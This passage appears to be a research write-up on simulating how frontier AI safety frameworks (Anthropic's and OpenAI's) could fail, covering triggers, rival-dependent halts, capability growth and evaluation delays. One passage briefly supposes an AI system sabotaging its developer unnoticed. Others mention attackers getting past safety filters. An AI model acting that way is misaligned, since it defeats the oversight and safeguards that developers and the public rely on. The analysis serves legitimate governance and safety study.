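| Which safeguard follows? | Assumption: at least the present protections for weapons; logging, security research and other projects for automated research | Judgment: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Judgment: security and deployment measures, with a safety case |
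| By when? | Codable: already in place for weapons. Assumption: target dates for many other projects | Codable: before release, or during development at Critical | Codable: before general release |
| What if it is missing? | Judgment: a delay in two situations that depend on competitors, otherwise management's discretion | Codable: no release, and at Critical no further development | Codable: no general release |
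| Can rivals change the answer? | Judgment: yes, through their distance behind Anthropic and their safety measures | Judgment: yes, if one releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Judgment: yes, if others do not adopt similar protocols |

A clause marked codable can still be difficult to code. Even for testing schedules, which look like the easiest part, it matters whether the timing depends on the calendar or on technical progress. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of improvements made after training. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it quadruples in about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. If it grows 81-fold a year, it quadruples in 3.8 months, so the assessment comes sooner. The present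 three-to-six-month schedule for Risk Reports does not depend on the speed of progress.

The extra analyses are a partial remedy. Anthropic must produce one when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. But the policy sets no deadline for reaching that decision. Suppose Anthropic starts using a stronger model internally the day after the date that one report covers. That report may come out 30 days later and the next one six months after that, so about seven months could pass before a scheduled report discussed the model. Staff may recognize the danger in the first week. The analyst has to choose whether the simulation triggers an extra analysis when staff recognize the danger, when management agrees, or when the public learns of it.

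Some of the projects that Anthropic plans for automated research have target dates in a separate roadmap, and work on them proceeds whether or not any trigger has fired. In the simple example, by contrast, building starts when the trigger fires. One goal was an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as the outsiders in Anthropic's reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives January 1, 2027 as the target and October 6, 2026 as the date of completion. For a project like this, the simulation should replace *g* + *b*, the trigger date plus the building time, with a completion date that may fall before or after the target.

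For the easier weapons threshold, Anthropic has already built classifier guards (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) and promises to keep them at least as robust as the original versions. A late trigger therefore matters little, and the simulation should test whether the guards keep up with attackers.

### A halt that depends on rivals

Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply only to models past the threshold for automated AI research, which it calls "highly capable." The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

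The second commitment covers careful competitors. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, Anthropic must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind or when the evidence about competitors is unclear, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

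To code the first commitment, let *L* be the number of months before the nearest competitor has a comparable model, and let *L*\* be the smallest lead that management considers significant. Anthropic's lead shrinks during a halt if the competitor keeps working, so the compulsory halt lasts at most

*h* = max(0, *L* − *L*\*).

If a halt delays the dangerous capability by as long as it lasts, exposure time becomes

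*E* = max(0, *g* + *b* − *c* − *h*),

where *c* is still the date on which the capability would have arrived without a halt. Take the developer whose bad luck left five months of exposure, and give it a lead of six months. If one month counts as a significant lead, the halt lasts five months and there is no exposure. If three months count, the halt ends after three and leaves two months of exposure. If nothing under six months counts, there is no compulsory halt and all five months remain.

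The policy does not specify which number to use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If he is right, a six-month reading would give the clause almost no effect among American rivals, while a one-month reading could make it matter quite often.

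A second ambiguity is how strong the evidence must be. Suppose Anthropic regards a three-month lead as significant and estimates its own lead at six months, with a range of two to ten. The simulated company would halt under a rule that uses the best estimate, but not under one that requires even the low end of the range to exceed three months. The second rule is closer to the phrase "clear evidence", but a cautious management could choose the first.

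OpenAI's clause on rivals works in the opposite direction. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the framework, says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

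An analyst could reasonably keep OpenAI's requirement in place throughout the simulation, because "may" doesn't oblige the company to relax it. The analyst could also have OpenAI relax the requirement to a level just above a rival's whenever the rival's release qualifies, after some weeks of checking. Under the second rule, one careless release can weaken two companies' safeguards. If the simulated companies have no information about their rivals, OpenAI keeps its requirement, but Anthropic has no compulsory halt.

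The analyst should run every plausible coding of an ambiguous phrase in the same set of futures. If the framework fails under one coding and succeeds under another, the wording is one of the conditions of failure, and the drafters could remove that condition by stating a number. If the results agree, the drafters don't need to debate the phrase. Until the drafters settle what the phrase means, the analyst should treat its interpretation as an uncertainty, along with whether management will comply.

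### A trigger that rests on an overall judgment

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on one judgment. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. Acceleration is dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. This rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

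Part of this is easy to write as a formula. If effective compute normally grows by a factor *G*₀ in a year and now grows by a factor *G*, the speedup is

*r* = ln *G* / ln *G*₀.

In Anthropic's example, the baseline is a ninefold increase and the doubled rate is an 81-fold increase, which gives *r* = 2. A programmer could make the trigger fire at *r* = 2, but the events of 2026 show that this would be only one reading of the policy.

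Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. On a ninefold baseline, 1.97 means growth of about 76-fold a year instead of 81-fold, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two.

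On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading and the documentation concerns a single model.

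The same clause therefore allows several triggers:

- **Observed speedup:** the trigger fires when the measured value of *r* reaches 2. It is simple and late, since a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place.
- **Expected speedup:** it fires when a forecast of *r* reaches 2 within a chosen number of months. The analyst then has to model the forecast and its errors.
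- **Precautionary reading:** it fires when *r* could plausibly be 2 or more. METR's later estimate was a speedup of about 2 with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The top of that range fires the trigger and the bottom does not.

The 118 days between July 15 and November 10 show roughly how far apart two defensible readings can be. If work on a safeguard started only when the trigger fired, and no halt applied, the later reading could add nearly four months of exposure. The earlier reading is not necessarily better, because METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, and an earlier halt might have been needless.

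The trigger also depends on which version of the policy the simulation follows. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI. If AI doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would stay steady. A trigger that measures AI's contribution would fire, but one based on version 3.4 would not fire until the shortage ended, when the pace might suddenly double.

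### Deciding what counts as failure

The definition of failure, like the criterion for comparing frameworks, has to be set before the first run. The basic measure is exposure time. A run is a joint failure if the trigger fires too late for the safeguard to be ready (*g* + *b* > *c*) and no halt covers the whole gap (*h* < *g* + *b* − *c*). If the trigger is late but a halt covers the gap, time is lost but the run is not a joint failure.

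A halt that only blocks release leaves the model on the company's servers, where employees can use it and thieves may try to copy it. The formula is wrong to treat every halt as if it kept the capability from existing. The simulation should count exposure to customers' misuse separately from exposure to theft and internal accidents, since a halt on release reduces only the first.

A safeguard may also be present but too weak. A simulation that records safeguards only as on or off will miss this, so each safeguard needs a strength and a required minimum based on the danger. For example, a filter might block 99 percent of test attacks at launch, when the required minimum is 95 percent. Three months later, attackers find a new way past it, the rate falls to 80 percent, and the repair takes a month. The simulation counts that month as exposure even though the developer met every deadline.

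The frameworks seldom supply the minimum. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because its safeguard sections generally state no level of assurance. Anthropic's promise to keep its weapons safeguards at least as robust as the original ones is easier to code, but a filter that never weakens could still become inadequate as attackers improve.

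The opposite failure is needless restriction, which is the time a halt or access limit applies even though the dangerous capability does not exist or the safeguard already works. False alarms cause it, as do halts that continue because nobody has the authority to end them. The precautionary trigger will probably produce more needless restriction than the others. Without this measure, an analyst could always improve a framework's score by making its trigger more sensitive.

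The cutoff for exposure needs the same care. With punctual evaluations and no halt, the developer in the example has some exposure once capability grows more than 1.2 times as fast as expected. If only exposure of more than 30 days counts as failure, the framework fails above 1.5 times the expected pace, and with a 90-day cutoff it fails only above 3 times. Readers using different cutoffs could therefore conclude from the same runs that the framework fails when growth is slightly faster than expected, or that it works until growth is three times as fast.

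Different dangers can justify different cutoffs. Nobody can take back stolen model weights, so a single day of weak security may be too many. A person with little training might need months to exploit a model's help with a weapon, which makes a 30-day cutoff easier to defend. Counting every day of exposure can also make scenario discovery less useful. If each test takes a week to process and every run includes at least a few unprotected days, every run fails, leaving no successes to compare with the failures. The analyst should state the cutoff for each danger and repeat the analysis with others, perhaps 0, 7, 30 and 90 days, to see whether the conditions that lead to failure change.

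### Mistakes in translation

Modelers can easily code what the drafters hoped for instead of what they wrote. In its row on basic chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises that it "will maintain or improve" its present protections, then adds that it expects to meet the stricter industry-wide criteria but cannot guarantee it. A modeler can code the promise as a rule, but should treat the expectation as an uncertain input, along with the roadmap's goals, which the policy describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

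A company can also do more than its written framework requires. In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, the analyst can simulate the written policy first and then add such a delay as a variation. If the framework succeeds only with the delay, its success depends on a choice that future management could reverse.

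Another mistake is to assume perfect compliance. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year. It completed one set of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, and it may well be right. A three-day delay would hardly matter in most simulations, but weak testing could delay a trigger by months without anyone noticing. Each kind of lapse should therefore have its own range of values, from none to somewhat worse than the company has reported.

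The remaining mistake is to count only harm, and only the developer's own. A framework that halts all work forever has no exposure time, so it scores best whenever the simulation leaves out needless restriction. Deciding whether to count exposure from other companies is harder. Anthropic defends its 2026 change by arguing that if a careful developer pauses, careless ones may take the lead. That argument suits the company's commercial interests, but it could still be correct. The old unconditional halt will almost certainly look better than the new policy if the simulation counts only Anthropic's own exposure, but if it counts exposure across the industry, the result depends on how rivals respond. Reporting both totals lets readers see whether the case for the change holds up, so that the analyst's choice of measure doesn't decide the question for them.

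## Generating capability arrival paths and capability mixes

A coded framework is triggered by capability growth, so each simulated future must include the day the warning sign appears and the day the dangerous capability first exists. An analyst can generate both dates without endorsing a forecast. The analyst writes down a few simple ways a capability might grow, has the computer sample the numbers for each, and records when each path crosses the warning level and the danger level.

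### One capability, counted in doublings

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supplies a convenient measure. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, then in *t* days it goes through

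*x*(*t*) = *t*/*D*

doublings, and it reaches a level *K* doublings away on day *c* = *K* × *D*.

Suppose the developer with the six-month warning believes the warning sign is four doublings away and the dangerous capability is six. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the warning sign appears on day 356 and the dangerous capability on day 534, which leaves 178 days, or about six months, to build a safeguard that takes 150. The developer would have 392 days at 196 days per doubling, which is METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. At 45 days per doubling, it would have only 90 days, as in the earlier example of a doubled pace.

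The distance to the warning sign does not change these warning periods. It matters mainly for work scheduled by date, such as the projects with target dates in Anthropic's roadmap.

### Departures from steady growth

The growth rate may change. If growth becomes *f* times as fast on day *s*, then from that day

*x*(*t*) = *s*/*D* + *f*(*t* − *s*)/*D*,

and a level that is still ahead on day *s* arrives on day *s* + (*KD* − *s*)/*f*. With *f* = 1.9 and a change on day 178, the warning comes on day 272 and the danger on day 365. The developer has 94 days instead of 178, so the safeguard is 56 days late.

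METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of both the 1.9 figure and the estimate of a roughly twofold speedup. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress on a benchmark index Anthropic uses has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

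OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts OpenAI's progress at 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's own estimate for the field since late 2024 is 14 points a year, which makes *f* about 1.2. The gap between the two developers may be real, or it may come from differences between their indexes. These ratios also apply to *f* only if an index point equals the same number of doublings at every level.

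Growth could also speed up with every doubling. If each doubling takes a fraction *q* of the time the previous one took, the level arrives on day *D*(1 − *q*^*K*)/(1 − *q*). With *D* = 89 and *q* = 0.9, the danger comes on day 417, only 111 days after the warning. With these values, infinitely many doublings fit into 890 days, so the analyst has to set a minimum doubling time. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity in finite time, but those data end before the acceleration at Anthropic.

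A sudden jump adds *J* doublings on day *s*:

*x*(*t*) = *t*/*D* + *J* from day *s* onward.

A level that the old path would have reached after day *s* now arrives on day *s* or day (*K* − *J*)*D*, whichever is later. When the warning and danger levels are two doublings apart, a jump of three doublings in the last 89 days before the warning takes the capability past both levels at once, so the trigger gives no lead time, however fast the developer can build.

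Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, seem to show such a jump. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The underlying skill may have improved more gradually. If an attack takes 32 steps, as on one of AISI's older networks, and each step succeeds independently 90 percent of the time, only 3 percent of attacks succeed. At 99 percent per step, 72 percent do. A safety framework has to cope with completed attacks, so the simulation should include the jump even if the skill behind it grew smoothly.

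A jump in capability can be hard to distinguish from a change in growth rate. As thezvi explains, the public models alone fit a single step at Claude Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but the trend looks steeper once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A jump shortens one warning period and a faster rate shortens every later one, so the simulation should be able to sample either or both.

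Growth may also level off. A simple curve that begins at the normal pace and approaches a ceiling *C* is

*x*(*t*) = *C*(1 − e^(−*t*/(*CD*))).

Level *K* arrives on day −*CD* ln(1 − *K*/*C*) if it is below the ceiling *C*, and otherwise never. With a ceiling of eight doublings, the warning comes on day 494 and the danger on day 987, so the developer has plenty of time. With a ceiling of five, the warning comes on day 716 but the danger never comes, so the whole of a halt that waits for a safeguard is needless restriction.

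The analyst cannot estimate the ceiling *C* from past data because, as METR points out, the left side of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. The analyst still has reasons to include a ceiling. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, though the recent speedup rules out the strongest versions of that view. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months but, according to Infobae, has little confidence in that conclusion.

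People also get more out of a model after its release, by giving it better tools or more computing power for each task. If a model stands at *x*₀ doublings when it comes out on day *r*, its capability in use is

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ + *U*(1 − e^(−(*t* − *r*)/*T*)),

where *U* is the total gain and *T* controls how quickly it comes. Take a model released half a doubling short of the danger level, with *U* = 1 and *T* = 90 days. It reaches the level 62 days after release, without any new training. A developer that tests only before release would not notice.

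AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives reason to take these gains seriously. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task in its main cyber suite to compare results over time. In its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release.

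### From software tasks to dangerous skills

The weakest part of this construction is that task length in software does not measure biological or cyber danger. AISI measures biology differently. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI models make a non-expert almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus than the internet alone does. Nobody has a formula for converting this increase into hours of programming.

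The simulation therefore needs an adjustable conversion from software skill to each dangerous skill. One option is *xᵢ*(*t*) = *aᵢ* × *x*(*t*), where *aᵢ* is the number of doublings in dangerous skill *i* for each doubling in software. If the warning and the danger are two doublings apart in the dangerous skill, and software horizons double every 89 days, the developer has 178/*aᵢ* days between them. That is 356 days if *aᵢ* is 0.5 and 89 days if it is 2. This fourfold difference is larger than the difference between METR's fastest and slowest trends, so *aᵢ* may matter more than the doubling time.

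Even in software, each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may therefore come from models moving through a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

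How fast time horizons grow can also depend on the success rate required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for coding agents working on the company's own research. From March to October 2026, they rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve METR uses, to these rates gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 141 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October, a doubling every 19 months. These estimates are rough because they use only two rates per month, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks measured. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents.

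That gap may explain part of the disagreement between fast and slow forecasters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's 80% horizon to argue that ability in real work grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predicted.

The right reliability level for a safety framework to use depends on the threat. A hacker who succeeds in one attempt out of five, and can make ten independent attempts, has an 89 percent chance of getting in at least once. An AI system that has to sabotage its developer without anyone noticing may get only one chance. Within the same future, the analyst could use a low-reliability horizon for the hacker and a high-reliability one for the AI saboteur.

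### Several domains at once

A capability mix is the set of levels that a model has reached in each dangerous domain at a given time. Real mixes are uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a similar contrast from METR's November update, in which skills that a computer can check kept improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

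When METR compared domains, it found similar exponential trends at different absolute levels. This suggests giving the domains a partly shared pace and separate distances to their danger levels. Let domain *i* grow *pᵢ* times as fast as the central trend, with

ln *pᵢ* = *σ*(√*ρ* × *Z* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *εᵢ*).

For each future, the computer draws one *Z* and one *εᵢ* per domain from a standard normal distribution. *Z* stands for whatever speeds up or slows down all domains together, such as the supply of chips, and *εᵢ* for what affects only one. The size of the variation is *σ*, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two domains' paces on a log scale. The paces vary independently when *ρ* is 0 and change in step when it is 1. No published estimate of *ρ* for dangerous capabilities seems to exist, so the analyst should try values across the whole range.

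Two domains with a correlation of 1 can still cross their danger levels at different times. If both double every 89 days, they cross about 30 days apart when one has a third of a doubling further to go, and about 300 days apart when it has 3.4 doublings further to go. Faster growth shortens both these gaps and the warning times, so triggers tend to occur close together in the futures where the developer is already short of time.

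Bunching matters if the same people build every safeguard. Suppose cyber and biology each give 180 days of warning, each safeguard takes the whole safety team 150 days, and the team finishes one before starting the next. If the cyber trigger fires on day 0, the cyber safeguard is ready on day 150, 30 days before it is needed.

| | Biology 30 days later | Biology 300 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Biology trigger fires | Day 30 | Day 300 |
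| Team starts on biology | Day 150 | Day 300 |
| Biology safeguard ready | Day 300 | Day 450 |
| Dangerous biology capability arrives | Day 210 | Day 480 |
| Exposure time without a halt | 90 days | None |

Any gap shorter than 120 days causes some exposure here. A reviewer examining the two domains separately would approve both plans, because each safeguard takes less time than its warning allows.

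Sharing the team equally from day 30 would be worse, because the cyber safeguard would be ready on day 270 and the biology safeguard on day 300, leaving 90 days of exposure in each domain. If the team drops cyber on day 30 and builds the biology safeguard first, biology has no exposure and cyber has 120 days. That could still be the better choice if the biological danger is much worse. Some safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model's weights, serve several domains. A developer that needs only this safeguard loses little when triggers arrive close together.

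The order of crossing matters most for AI research, because progress there can speed up the other domains. Davidson describes a loop in which more capable models do more of the research that produces still more capable models. METR attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's present acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. The simulation could multiply every domain's growth rate by *f* once AI research crosses its level. If that crossing happens on the day the biology trigger fires, and *f* is 1.9, the 180 days of warning shrink to 95 and the safeguard is 55 days late. If it happens after the dangerous biology capability has arrived, the warning remains 180 days.

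### Setting the ranges

METR's January estimates are a good starting point, partly because they differ so much. The doubling time is 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since 2019. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, just outside the 131-day estimate's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

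In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, which at the fast rate delays reaching any fixed level by about 29 days. If the cut affects only the latest models in a two-year trend, the doubling time rises from 89 to about 93 days. The choice of tasks creates more uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling.

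AISI's cyber estimates changed even faster. AISI put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The second estimate looked fairly solid, because leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months would have been a poor basis for predicting these two models, even though it fairly summarized the February data.

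Experts' forecasts vary much more widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* contrasts leaders of AI laboratories who expect AGI within one to four years with a large survey of researchers whose median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047. The wording of the question alone can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years. Naam doesn't dispute that benchmark horizons have grown quickly, and slow forecasts often assume a plateau or a weak conversion from benchmarks to real work. The simulation can represent either directly, so an analyst should not try to match every slow forecast with a very long doubling time.

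It is reasonable to make the ranges wider than the experts' spread, because experts learn from the same measurements and can all be wrong in the same direction. The survey's median moved 13 years from one round to the next. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put METR's doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, with new models and new tasks, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024 was 89 days.

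Individual experts' ranges can also be too narrow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports having predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Starting from five hours, this range implies doubling times of about 120 to 220 days and so excludes the 89-day rate that METR published two weeks later. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. A 20th to 80th percentile range should miss 40 percent of the time, so one miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, but using such a range as the boundary of a stress test would be risky.

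The ranges below are illustrative first choices. For doubling times, they run from half the fastest published estimate to twice the slowest.

| Input | Evidence | First range to try |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, software | 89, 131 and 196 days (METR) | 45 to 390 days |
| Doubling time, cyber | 4.7 and 8 months, with two newer models faster (AISI) | 70 to 490 days |
| Change of growth rate, *f* | 1.3 to 3 at Anthropic, about 1.2 at OpenAI | 0.5 to 4 |
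| Sudden jump, *J* | A hard cyber test went from no successes to all | 0 to 4 doublings |
| Ceiling, *C* | No slowdown in METR's data, possible limits on computing | None, or 1 to 20 doublings from today |
| Gains after release, *U* | Higher token limits and later versions helped in AISI's tests | 0 to 2 doublings |
| Conversion from software, *aᵢ* | No established formula | 0.25 to 4 |
| Correlation of pace, *ρ* | Similar trends across domains, no direct estimate | 0 to 1 |

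The analyst should sample multiplicative inputs, such as doubling times, evenly on a log scale. Otherwise, more than half of the software futures would have doubling times above 200 days, and few would cover the fast end of the range.

A range that is too wide produces some futures that readers find implausible, but readers who are sure that horizons will not double every 50 days can ignore a failure that occurs only at that rate. If the range is too narrow, the runs miss the failure and no reader learns of it. Wide ranges do make the share of failed runs even less meaningful than usual, because analysts can change it by adding more extreme futures.

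### Ruling out impossible combinations

Wide ranges make it easier to count the same progress twice. The 89-day trend since 2024 already includes any gains from new training methods, better tools and help from AI over that period. An analyst who multiplies that trend by a speedup measured against an earlier, slower period counts some of the acceleration twice. Gains after release can also be counted twice. METR chooses suitable tools for each model and checks that it had enough tokens, so its trend already includes some of these gains. AISI's trend leaves most of them out because AISI uses simple tools and a fixed token limit. The same value of *U* would therefore be too high for METR's trend and possibly too low for AISI's.

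Other combinations are contradictory. A ceiling cannot lie below a level that models have already reached, and a warning sign cannot require more capability than the danger it warns of. Correlations can also conflict. If cyber tends to slow when biology speeds up, and biology tends to slow when AI research speeds up, then cyber cannot also have a strong tendency to slow when AI research speeds up. The formula with a shared *Z* avoids conflicting correlations.

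It helps to sample causes before their effects. A chip shortage that slows one domain should usually slow the others in the same future, so the computer should first sample whether a shortage occurs and then calculate each domain's growth. Sampling each domain's plateau separately would produce many futures in which the shortage affects only biology.

The analyst should discard a future only if it contradicts itself or an established fact, and should record the number discarded and the reasons. A future with a large jump, a weak conversion and two triggers in the same week may be unlikely, but it is possible. Deleting it because it looks strange would reintroduce the forecasting that the method is meant to avoid.

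## Simulating evaluations, safeguards and the actors' behavior

A capability path gives the date a warning sign appears, but a developer can act on the sign only after a test detects it. The simulation therefore needs rules for how late the tests are, how long safeguards take to build, how long they remain strong enough, and what everyone involved does in the meantime.

### How far tests trail a model

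*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of testing small enough to insert into a larger simulation. The paper is older than today's AI models, but its mathematics does not depend on them. The paper places all dangers on one scale, *y*, and assigns the test suite a sensitivity, *r*(*y*), at each point. Sensitivity is roughly the number of tests per unit of danger that a sufficiently capable AI model would pass. An AI model whose true level is *y*ₜ fails every test above that level, and evaluators use the severity of the most severe test it passes as their estimate of *y*ₜ.

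If *y*\* is the level at which the trigger should fire, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing is

P(detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*),

where the integral runs from *y*\* to *y*ₜ. The integral is zero when the AI model has only just reached *y*\*, so the tests always need some further progress before they can reveal the crossing. With a constant sensitivity *k*, the chance becomes 1 − exp(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)).

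If a model passes *k* tests per unit of danger on average, at irregular intervals, the nearest pass below its true level is about 1/*k* of a unit down, and the estimate is too low by that amount. The estimate is about half a unit too low with *k* = 2 and about two units too low with *k* = 0.5. The shortfall is smaller near the bottom of the scale, where there is less room for it.

Bova and colleagues compare strong tests with weak ones that have a quarter of the sensitivity. Danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the true level rises by one unit per time step. If sensitivity is constant across the scale, the strong tests detect the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps and the weak ones after 1.5. The weak tests miss it altogether just under 10 percent of the time.

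In the second version, sensitivity falls to 0.1 at level 6, just above the threshold, as might happen if evaluators could not afford harder tests. The chance of never detecting the crossing is then about 0.1 with strong testing and 0.4 with weak testing. Initial sensitivities of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones reproduce these results, giving exp(−(2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = 0.09 and exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = 0.41.

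In this second version, the average delay of the weak tests falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps even though the tests are worse, because the average covers only detected crossings and many late detections have become misses. An analyst who looked only at average delay would see an improvement, so the simulation should record a miss as a trigger that never fires.

The analyst can apply the model to the capability paths by measuring *y* in doublings. In each run the computer draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1, and the test reveals the warning sign −ln *U*/*k* doublings after it appears. At 89 days per doubling, the developer in the running example has 178 days of warning, 28 more than it needs to build its safeguard. With *k* = 2, the average delay is 45 days, and 53 percent of delays are longer than 28 days. With *k* = 0.5, the average delay is 178 days, as long as the entire warning period,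 and 85 percent of delays are longer than 28 days.

The computer then moves each detection to the date of the next scheduled test and adds the time needed to process the results. A time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, partly because staff have to restart broken runs and check for cheating. Testing monthly instead of quarterly shortens the wait, but it does not raise *k* if the evaluators use the same tests each time. Bova and colleagues assume that a model that has failed a test will fail it again.

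The delay is a number of doublings, so faster growth should shorten it in days, but only if evaluators build harder tests fast enough to keep up. Suppose a team can add only a fixed amount of sensitivity per month. If the doubling time falls from 89 to 45 days, each month's work has to cover twice as many doublings, so *k* falls from 2 to about 1. The average delay stays at 45 days, while the warning shrinks to 90 days.

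### Where the tests run out

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the drop in sensitivity is a realistic assumption. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described its expanded task suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's own formula shows why. If *h* is a model's 50% horizon, its success rate on tasks of length *ℓ* is

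*p* = 1/(1 + (*ℓ*/*h*)^*β*),

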